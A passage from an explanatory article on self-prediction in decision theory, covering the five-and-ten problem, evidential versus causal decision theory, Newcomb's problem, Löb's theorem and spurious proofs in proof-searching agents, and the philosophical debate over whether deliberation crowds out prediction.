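# Self-Prediction and the Problem of an Agent Knowing Its Own Choice Too Early

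## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own action. The agent may be a person, a computer program or an idealised reasoner in a mathematical model, and the forecast may be certain or only probable. Theories of rational choice generally require an agent to compare what would happen under each of its options and take the best one. This becomes hard when the agent already knows, or thinks it knows, which option it will take, because it must still put a value on options it believes it won't take. Philosophers came to this problem by asking whether someone who is deciding can also predict the decision, and artificial intelligence researchers came to it by trying to specify how a program should choose when it can reason about its own code.

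### A choice between $5 and $10

Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. An agent may take one of them, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10. Researchers call this choice the five-and-ten problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses it because the agent has nothing to find out about the world and only has to pick the larger sum.

To choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, the agent needs a value for each, because whether it should take the $5 depends on what taking the $10 would bring. It takes only one bill, so one of the two values always concerns an action it does not take. A claim about what would happen if the agent took some action, including one it will not take, is called a counterfactual, and every comparison of options needs one.

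The value of an act is usually computed as its expected utility. One lists the act's possible outcomes, multiplies the worth of each by its probability if one performs the act, and adds the results. A natural reading of "its probability if one performs the act" is conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard definition, in which the probability of a state S given an act A is P(S & A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

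The proviso matters here. Let the agent be certain that it will take the $5. Then the probability that it takes the $10 is 0. The probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10 cannot be larger, so that is 0 as well:

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

The fraction is undefined. It is also undefined for "gets $0" and "gets a million dollars," so the agent has no value to compare with $5.

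One response is to reject the formula that defines conditional probability as a ratio. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues that the ratio does not capture what conditional probability means, because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero, even where the conditional probability has a clear value. Hájek would take conditional probability as basic instead. An agent could then believe that taking the $10 brings $10, whatever it expects to do. This removes the division by zero, but the axioms of probability do not determine which belief the agent should hold, since an agent certain of taking the $5 could just as consistently believe that taking the $10 brings $0.

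Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, instead require the agent's model of the world to give every available action a positive probability, because the agent could not otherwise deliberate about taking it. They accept an odd result, in which the agent follows a fixed rule that determines each action while its model treats those actions as uncertain.

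If an agent gives an action a positive probability, the action's conditional expected value is defined, but it may be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. Going right therefore looks terrible, so the agent always goes left. The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a circuit fault, expects to take the $10 if and only if the fault occurs, and estimates that the fault would do $50 of damage. Conditional on taking the $10, the fault is certain, so the expected value of taking it is $10 − $50 = −$40. The agent has calculated this correctly, and it takes the $5 as a result.

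### Four effects on a valuation

These cases show that an agent's forecast of its own action can make the value of an option undefined, arbitrary, self-confirming or self-defeating.

A value is *undefined* when the agent's method for calculating it gives no answer. For example, an agent certain that it will take the $5 would have to divide by zero to calculate the value of taking the $10.

The method's answer is *arbitrary* when neither logic nor experience ties it to the facts. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that gets its estimates from a market of bettors. Bets on what the $10 would bring are void whenever the agent takes the $5, so a bettor who prices the $10 at nothing never loses money.

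A value is *self-confirming* when it leads an agent to make a choice that prevents the value from being corrected or makes it true. The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that trusts itself to maximise money. The agent supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must be the larger sum, and so takes it.

A value is *self-defeating* when the agent's confidence that it will act on the value makes the value wrong. For example, in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who predicts well, rock becomes a losing throw once the player is sure of throwing it.

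Philosophers call decisions with the last two effects self-reinforcing and self-frustrating. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden examine theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what they believe they will do.

The effects can occur together. In Garrabrant's market, the price of a bet conditional on taking the $10 is arbitrary because the agent never takes it. That price also keeps the agent from taking the $10, so it is never tested. The effects still need separate names because a remedy for one can fail to fix another. Giving every action a positive probability prevents the undefined value but doesn't help the agent that fears cosmic rays.

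### Agents outside and inside their world

Many models of choice avoid this problem because the agent in them doesn't need to predict itself. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses as input and produces pictures as output. Alexei can work through every sequence of presses and pick the one that scores best. Since Alexei is outside the game, no fact about the game is a fact about what Alexei will press.

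Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that world, and she can reason about it as she reasons about the weather. She has no function to give inputs to, and only one action will actually occur, so it is unclear what it means for her to pick an action that is better than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent in Emmy's position *embedded* and one in Alexei's position *dualistic*.

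Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction and note that the outside view is accurate for a program playing chess or Go, which helps to explain why AI research uses it so widely. An agent inside its environment can regard its action both as something it chooses and as a consequence of the environment's state. In their example, looking at cat pictures is a way to procrastinate, and it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

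An agent that is part of the world can predict its own actions, and one idealised kind of agent cannot avoid doing so. The output of a deterministic program, one without any randomness, follows by logic alone from its code and input, just as the product of 17 and 23 follows from the rules of arithmetic. The axioms of probability assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent whose beliefs obey them exactly is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it is certain of everything that follows from what it knows. If such an agent is a deterministic program that knows its own source code and the situation it faces, its action is one of those consequences, so it must be certain of the action before it has compared any options.

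No real agent is logically omniscient, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that limited reasoners still face the problem, because they may also find out what they are going to do. Such an agent could examine a short piece of its own code, or notice that it has taken the left path on every previous day.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

An embedded agent's action can be evidence about the world as well as a way of changing it, and the two main theories of rational choice disagree about whether the evidence should count. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one takes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by what it would bring about, with its causes held fixed. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, a is an action, e an outcome, u(e) the worth of that outcome, and s a hidden state of the world that may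 influence both the action and the outcome. Both theories choose the action with the highest value V(a):

EDT: V(a) = Σₑ u(e) · P(e | a), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: V(a) = Σₑ u(e) · P(e | do(a)), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The expression do(a) means imagining that the action is set from outside, which cuts its connection to its usual causes. The formulas differ only in the last factor. An agent using EDT updates its beliefs about the hidden state based on the action, and an agent using CDT does not.

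The theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

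| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT treats the choice as evidence of the prediction, so taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because nothing the agent does now can alter the prediction. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any q. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

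A Newcomblike problem is a decision in which something in the environment predicts or resembles the agent. Everitt and colleagues think these problems are fairly common, because employers judge whether applicants are trustworthy and a predictor might read an AI system's source code.

Self-prediction affects the two theories differently. EDT needs P(s | a), which the ratio definition leaves undefined when the action has probability zero. An agent certain of taking both boxes therefore cannot compute the value of taking one. CDT looks safer because it need not assign the agent's acts any probability, as the philosopher James Joyce observed in an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The agent that feared a circuit fault also does better under CDT. The chance of a fault stays at 1 in 1,000 whichever bill the agent considers, so the expected value of taking the $10 is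 0.999 × $10 + 0.001 × (−$40) = $9.95, against $4.95 for the $5.

But that calculation used P(e | s, a), the probability of what happens when an undamaged agent takes the $10, and this agent is certain that it won't take the $10 while undamaged. Because the probability is conditional on the action, CDT has to get it from a causal model that covers actions the agent never takes.

Robert Stalnaker proposed another version of CDT, which relies on conditionals such as "if I took the $10, I would get $10". He counts a conditional as true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds, or if its first half holds in no possible world. If "I take the $10" means "this program outputs 10", and the program provably outputs 5, then the first half is true in no possible world. "If I took the $10, I would get $10" and "if I took the $10, I would get $0" are therefore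 both true, and the theory gives no ground for choosing between them. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the need to reason about logically impossible actions rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

CDT also depends on self-prediction through P(s). Someone who is sure that they will take both boxes and that the predictor is accurate should expect the opaque box to be empty. In Newcomb's problem, this lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. In problems with different payoffs, it can change which action ranks highest.

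### Proof, provability and Löb's theorem

Some agents that researchers have studied search for proofs about what their actions would lead to, instead of using probabilities. The way these agents go wrong depends on a theorem of mathematical logic.

A formal theory consists of axioms, written in a precise language, and rules for deriving further sentences. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A computer can check a proof. Logicians can encode sentences and proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. They write □P for the arithmetical sentence "P is provable".

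Provable and true are different things. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to build a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable". Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it, and for that reason it is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Martin Löb's answer three years later took the form of a general theorem:

If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", then it proves P.

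In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P. The theorem holds for Peano Arithmetic and other theories strong enough to reason about their own proofs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only in the trivial case where it already proves P, even though everything it proves is true of the numbers. This is strange because it seems that a sound theory should accept the statement for every P. But suppose P is "0 = 1". The statement then means that the theory never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent, and Gödel had shown that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

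Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof through a joke argument that Santa Claus is real. The argument uses a sentence, S, that reads "if S is true, Santa is real". If we assume that S is true, then both this conditional and its condition hold, so Santa is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa is real, which is exactly what S says. S is therefore true without the assumption, and it follows that Santa is real.

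Löb's proof replaces "true" in the joke with "provable". Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, the theory can also prove that S is provable, and the two proofs together give a proof of P. So P is provable. The theorem assumes that the theory proves "if P is provable, then P", so P follows. The theory has now derived "if S is provable, then P", which is S. Since S is proved, the theory can also prove that S is provable, and therefore P.

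The theorem is connected to choice through self-reference. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose papers often cite the theorem. According to MIRI's announcement of the introduction, *New report* (2015), the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

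### Why study such an easy choice

People have no trouble taking the $10, even when they know beforehand that they will. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that if they try to imagine taking the $5, they may think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This is harmless because the $5 still looks like the worse option. A formal agent can instead take the $5, knowing that it does, and have absurd expectations about taking the $10.

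Demski and Garrabrant argue that the right answer looks obvious to whoever sets the problem because that person is outside it. Anyone who asks how different agents would fare with the two bills has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so that one agent can be swapped for another. Making that separation is most of the difficulty, because the agent inside the problem cannot observe how the world would respond to a different agent in its place.

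The five-and-ten problem interests them because people evidently do something when they choose, yet attempts to write it down as a formal procedure keep producing agents that can take the smaller sum. They read this as a sign that the basic concepts of agency are wrong or incomplete, and they think developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems while still relying on those concepts. They say they are not worried that future AI systems will have trouble with knowledge of their own actions, and in most cases they don't directly connect puzzles of this kind to particular failures. They leave open how much AI development actually needs such conceptual work, which would take a longer argument.

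## Whether a person deciding can predict the decision

An agent that is certain of taking the $5 gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, which leaves the $10 without a value. Some philosophers would object to the agent assigning that probability, because they think people who are still deciding should not give their own options any probabilities. Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, made this a principle for every adequate model of choice. Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended a similar view against its critics.

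In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among options does not assign any of them a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, is that the person assigns them no probabilities at all. Both theses apply only to the choice a person is making now. Other people may predict that choice, and Levi also lets the person predict their own later choices.

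Spohn is stricter about later choices. If someone says they are very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, Spohn takes this as a forecast of circumstances, such as the weather or an offer of 1,000 marks for wearing shorts. Once the person has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is no longer appropriate.

### The betting argument

Spohn gives two reasons for the principle. One is that a person chooses by considering what each act would lead to and how much they would like the result, not how likely they are to perform the act. Nobody could therefore work out the probabilities the person assigns to their own acts from their choices or preferences.

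The other reason concerns measurement. Many decision theorists identify a person's probability for an event with the rate at which they would bet on it. Suppose someone would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Their betting rate for rain, and therefore their probability, is the price divided by the prize, or 0.6. If the prize doubles, their price should double too, so that the rate stays the same.

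Suppose a person must choose between option A, worth 10 to them, and option B, worth 9. They would normally choose A. Someone offers them a bet that costs 3 and pays 5 if they choose B. Buying the bet and choosing B yields 9 + 5 − 3 = 11, which is more than the 10 they would get from A, so they do both. The bet was meant to measure how likely they were to choose B, but it gave them a reason to choose B.

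Changing the size of the bet shows that the odds are not what matters:

| Bet on choosing B | Price ÷ prize | Value of buying the bet and choosing B | Better than A without a bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 3, pays 5 | 0.6 | 11 | Yes |
| Costs 1.2, pays 2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | No |
| Costs 18, pays 20 | 0.9 | 11 | Yes |

The bets costing 3 and 1.2 offer the same odds, yet only the larger one is worth taking. The bet costing 18 offers much worse odds than the bet costing 3 but is equally attractive. Whether a bet is worth taking depends only on whether its prize exceeds its price by more than 1, the gap between A and B. The person therefore has no stable betting rate for B and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for B.

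Levi reaches the same conclusion by treating the bet and the act as a single choice. Suppose A, the option the person already prefers, is worth 10, and a bet pays 5 if they choose it. Buying the bet and choosing A is worth 15 minus the price, which is at least 10 at any price up to 5. The person should therefore be willing to pay the full 5, so their betting rate for A is 1. If that rate is their probability, they are certain that they will choose A.

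Levi thinks this certainty would make the theory of rational choice pointless. He holds that an option is available to someone only if they are not certain they will reject it. B would then be unavailable, as would every inferior option in every decision, so the rule "choose the best available option" would never exclude anything. To avoid this, Levi denies that a deliberating person has probabilities for their options. He accepts that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, and that someone could have probabilities for their own options without contradicting themselves, but he thinks these would be useless for deciding.

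### Which premises the critics reject

Rabinowicz points out that betting on an act is different from deciding to perform it. Buying the bet on B is worth 11 only if the person then chooses B. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that they would choose A and lose the 3 they paid. Buying the bet is then worth 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.8, so they should refuse it. Spohn's argument assumes they are certain that they will act rationally once they have bet. But someone who is certain of that, and can work out which option is best, is already certain of what they will do. The argument for the strong thesis therefore works only if the weak thesis is false.

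Rabinowicz makes a similar objection to Levi. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, a person may be willing to buy a bet while choosing A, but unwilling to buy the bet considered by itself. Levi replies that in his example the bet and the act form one option under the person's control, so there is no room for doubt about following through. He adds that someone who considers the bet by itself has stopped deliberating about A.

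This reply makes Levi's calculation correct but weakens the link between the price a person will pay for the bet and what they believe. If the person controls both the bet and the act, the price shows only that they prefer A, not how strongly they expected to choose A before anyone offered the bet.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek both reject the premise that probabilities are betting rates. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), Joyce argues that Levi relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. A probability may still exist even if it is hard to measure because betting on it would change it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek gives the example of being confident that he will fall asleep tonight. A bet that paid him a million dollars for falling asleep would keep him awake and make him much less confident, so it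 would not measure the confidence he had before he made it.

Hájek also rejects Levi's assumption that a rational person must be certain of choosing rationally. Whether someone is rational is a matter of fact, and their evidence about it usually leaves some doubt. Even a person with no such doubt may need time to work out which option is best, and until then they can be unsure what they will choose. Hájek adds that people are able to do things they are certain they won't do, so someone who is sure of ordering red wine can still order white.

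The remaining argument is Spohn's, that probabilities for acts have no use. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, but he thinks these probabilities help to explain how people reach decisions. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Yang Liu and Huw Price, 2019) describes his account. As an option starts to look better, the person becomes more confident that they will decide on it. Deliberation normally ends when they are certain, and becoming certain is how they make the decision. Forming a belief this way would be wishful thinking about most subjects, but a belief about one's own decision can make itself true, so forming it gives the person evidence for it. For the same reason, Joyce holds that a person who is deliberating freely may ignore earlier evidence about what they are likely to do.

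Hájek cites other theories that use probabilities for a person's own choices. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a person starts with a probability for each option, uses those probabilities to calculate the options' expected utilities, and then raises the probability of the options that do better than average. The person repeats these steps until they settle on a choice. Deliberation in this model consists largely of revising a self-prediction, so the model cannot work if self-prediction is ruled out.

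### How far the gap spreads

If people have no probabilities for their own options, they must also lack probabilities for many other things. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq, so if he can't have a probability for going, he can't have one for her worrying.

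Spohn had drawn this consequence himself, and Levi applies it to Newcomb's problem. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the million is in the box. Let x be the probability that they take one box. The million is there if they take one box and the predictor is right, or if they take two and the predictor is wrong:

0.70 = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so x ≈ 0.704

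Their belief about the box gives them a probability for their own choice. Levi concludes that a problem that supplies these figures is not a proper decision problem, and that EDT and CDT do not really conflict over it. Few philosophers on either side of that dispute would accept his conclusion. It would mean that a person could have good evidence about what is in a box and be unable to use that evidence when deciding what to do about the box.

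In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think such gaps are less strange than they sound. They describe a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident that the butler was guilty until she found new evidence at lunch. She is still working out what it means. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and she hasn't yet reached a new figure. Any reasoner who takes time to update has gaps like this, and deciding is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do.

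Marple's case makes the gap look ordinary, but it doesn't explain why someone who is deciding must have one. Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran for an explanation. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by examining your own mind for evidence. Moran thinks questions about your present actions work the same way. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order it. While you are still making up your mind, you can answer the second question only by answering the first, so you can come to know what you will do only by deciding.

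Understood in this way, the thesis rules out only forecasts that people base on evidence about themselves while deciding. It allows the growing confidence that Joyce describes. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi does not.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses a thought experiment to argue that predicting and deciding are distinct, although both give you a view of your future. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They promise not to make you do anything out of character, and they tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them and predict that you will walk.

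This distinction supports a rule about how people should use predictions of their own choices better than it supports the claim that they have no such predictions. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis as a rule of this kind, under which it is irrational to take predictions of one's own choice into account while deciding. A person could follow that rule and still have the predictions.

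### Choices believed to be predetermined

A person may believe that the past and the laws of nature already determine what they will do, without knowing what that is. Arif Ahmed devised cases in which such a person appears to choose badly by following causal decision theory (CDT). In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment examines two of these cases and proposes a theory to handle them.

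In one case, you must either raise your arm or keep it down. Each option is a bet on the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that you keep your arm down. You are certain that the past and the laws determine everything you do, and that you can influence neither.

| | Past and laws determine "arm down" | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
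| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Let p be the probability that the past and the laws determine "arm down". Nothing you do now affects them, so CDT uses the same p for both options:

Raise your arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Keep it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm pays $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. But you are certain that if you raise your arm, the past and the laws did not determine that you would keep it down, so you will lose $1. If you keep it down, they did, and you will win $1. Based on these two results, EDT recommends keeping it down. Ahmed and Kment both think this is the right choice.

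In this example, p is also the probability that you keep your arm down, so the calculation uses one that Spohn and Levi would forbid. Leaving p out would not solve CDT's problem, because CDT recommends raising your arm whatever p is. The problem comes from the $10 and −$10 outcomes, which you know cannot occur.

CDT includes these outcomes because of how its defenders usually interpret "if I raised my arm". Suppose the past and the laws determine that you keep it down. According to the philosopher David Lewis, the nearest world in which you raise it has almost the same past as ours and a small violation of our laws just before your arm goes up. The bet concerns the actual past and the actual laws, so you would win $10 in that world. Some philosophers instead keep the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly. Kment shows that this approach gives the right answer here, but that it too fails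 if the bet is worded slightly differently.

Kment proposes valuing an option by what would probably follow if you took it and every fact your decision doesn't causally affect stayed as it actually is. You also assume that the option is compatible with those facts. In the arm case, raising your arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if they don't determine that you keep it down, so raising it is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1.

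This amounts to using EDT assuming that unaffected facts determine your choice, and CDT assuming that they do not. If you are unsure which assumption is true, you take a weighted average of the two valuations. In Newcomb's problem, small doubts can change this average greatly. Suppose the weights are your probabilities for the two assumptions, and the predictor is 99% accurate under both. Taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking two under EDT and $1,000 less under CDT. A probability of only about 0.1% that unaffected facts determine your choice would be enough to favour one box. Kment accepts that the theory sometimes disagrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem, and rejects the general principle that an option is better if it does better in every state one cannot affect.

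The theory only requires you to estimate how likely it is that something determines your choice, so you can apply it without predicting which option you will take. If you do know which option the facts determine, the theory has the same difficulty as EDT. Someone certain that the past determines "arm down" cannot suppose that raising the arm is compatible with the past, unless they have a conditional belief about raising it that is defined without dividing by the probability of raising it, which is zero.

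### If the thesis were true

If Spohn and Levi are right, the five-and-ten problem arises because the model wrongly assigns a probability to "I take the $5." Without that probability, there is no division by zero. Spohn prefers a type of model Peter Fishburn developed, in which a person has a separate set of probabilities for outcomes under each act and none for the acts themselves. Under one set, taking the $5 would bring $5, and under another, taking the $10 would bring $10. Rabinowicz notes that EDT could still work in a similar form, because it needs only the probability of each outcome given each act.

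This remedy is harder to apply to an agent that can read its own program. If the program is deterministic, the agent may be able to work out from the code which bill it will take. Telling the agent that it has no probability for its action does not stop it from doing the calculation.

Hájek suggests an awkward reply on Levi's behalf, that perhaps an ideally rational agent sees at once which option is best. Such an agent would never deliberate, so a thesis about deliberation wouldn't apply to it. The same is true of a logically omniscient program, which is certain of its action from the start.

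Less perfect programs do take time to decide, and some of them cannot predict themselves correctly. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who is shown a machine's prediction of what he will do and tries to do the opposite. It then considers the case where Bob is himself the machine. A program written to act this way cannot correctly forecast its output and then act on the forecast, because if it forecasts that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. Most programs have no such rule. A program that does whatever it forecasts will always forecast correctly, so the ability to choose does not by itself rule out self-prediction.

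A designer could instead keep the forecast from the part of the program that makes the choice. Rabinowicz considers a similar idea about people, in which one part of the mind forms beliefs, another makes choices, and some beliefs do not pass between them. If the program has a copy running on another computer, the barrier would also have to block forecasts of the copy's choice. Hájek gives the example of a twin who will choose exactly as he does, so any probability he assigns to the twin's choice is also a probability for his own. But if the value of the program's options depends on what the copy does, the barrier would hide information needed to evaluate them.

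Liu and Price discuss a person whose phone predicts what they will order for breakfast. They don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for the decision. One could likewise exclude the part of a program that reads the code, and the thesis would then remain true of the part that chooses. But this only settles which part we call the agent. The part that chooses may still receive the forecast and use it to value the options.

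Levi makes the more modest claim that an agent may have such forecasts but must not use them to calculate expected values. This claim is easier to apply to a program. The designer has to build it in as a rule, because a program that values its actions by reasoning from everything it knows, including its own code, will otherwise break it.

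## The five-and-ten problem

A program that evaluates its options by searching for proofs breaks Levi's rule against using forecasts of one's own choice, because its proofs can use its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant describe such a program choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program takes the $5, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

### How the agent proves that the $5 is better

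The problem involves two programs, an agent and a universe. Each can refer to its own source code and the other's through quining, a standard programming technique.

```
Agent:
    spend a long time looking for a proof of any sentence like this,
    where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:
        "if Agent outputs 5, then Universe outputs x, and
         if Agent outputs 10, then Universe outputs y"
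    if there is a proof in which x is larger than y, output 5
    otherwise, output 10

Universe:
    if Agent outputs 5, output 5
    if Agent outputs 10, output 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If it searches long enough, it finds such a proof, even though the $5 is worse.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, so does the universe, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0". The second half looks false, but Löb's theorem shows that the agent can prove P:

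1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P, unless it has already found a proof of another sentence that ranks the $5 higher. In both cases it outputs 5.
3. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10. In formal logic, an "if" sentence whose condition is false counts as true, whatever follows the "then". The second half of P is therefore true as well.
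5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's own theory can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove this also proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and outputs 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5.

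P is true exactly when the agent takes the $5, because taking the $10 would yield $10 and make P false. A proof of P is therefore also a proof that the agent will take the $5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the agent is in effect following the rule of taking the $5 whenever it can prove that it will, which is obviously a bad rule when stated that way.

More thinking does not correct the error, because the agent has not proved anything false. It can also read the universe's code and prove that if it outputs 10, the universe outputs 10. This is consistent with P, because both sentences are true if the agent never outputs 10. Together they imply that it never does, which is also true. Extra time makes the outcome worse, since an agent that stops searching before it finds a proof of P takes the $10 by default.

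Experience does not help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what happens when it does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats spurious proofs as another form of the problem that affects Garrabrant's market of bettors. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation usually does not help because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent 95% certain that it faces this choice can reason the same way within that 95%.

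### Why the order of the search matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent acts only on proofs that favour the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions bring, and then take the better one. Step 2 of the argument fails for this agent, because even if P is provable, the agent might first find a proof that the $5 brings $5 and the $10 brings $10. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first.

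Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) works out the dependence exactly for an idealised agent that can ask an oracle whether Peano Arithmetic proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, asking whether the theory proves that the action brings that payoff, and records the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it takes the $10 if there is a tie.

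The theory always proves an action's true payoff. It proves a false one only if it also proves that the agent won't take the action. In that case it proves every payoff on that action's list, so the agent records the first. Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff on the $10's list is below both 5 and the first payoff on the $5's list.

| First payoff checked for the $5 | First payoff checked for the $10 | Agent takes |
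|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 10 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

Suppose the agent checks the value 5 first for the $5 and the value 0 first for the $10. If the theory proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, the theory does prove that the agent won't take the $10.

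The argument fails if both lists start with 0. The agent would still record 0 for the $10, but it might also record 0 for the $5, and the tie would lead it to take the $10. To rule that out, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that a certain sentence is unprovable, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

A real program has no oracle and might check short proofs first. This works well with the two bills, because the payoff of each is very easy to prove. But Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) how the spurious proof could become the shorter one. Suppose the universe performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The payoffs are the same, but an ordinary proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10 now has to work through the calculation. A spurious proof can skip it, because the agent never reaches that part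 of the program. If the universe paid $0 after the calculation instead of $10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that in a universe that is hard enough to predict, the shortest proof will be spurious. This conclusion depends on more than proof length, because Löb's theorem supplies the spurious proof only if the theory can show that the agent would act on it. When a commenter tried to construct an example, Slepnev objected that the agent might find a different proof first, so the example's statement P could be provable without being true.

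Short proofs may not be a good guide to what an action would really bring. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 1 yields 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while any other action yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano Arithmetic proves that this action yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

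Since Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it seems that action 1 would pay 10. Yet the theory proves that it would pay 0:

- If the agent took action 1, the theory would have proved that action 1 pays 10.
- The theory could also prove that the agent takes action 1, so it would prove that the payoff is 10 and therefore that the theory is consistent.
- By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the payoff would be 0.

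The agent therefore takes action 2. Unlike the spurious proof about the two bills, this proof doesn't rely on showing that the agent avoids action 1, which the theory cannot prove.

### A car that takes the slow route

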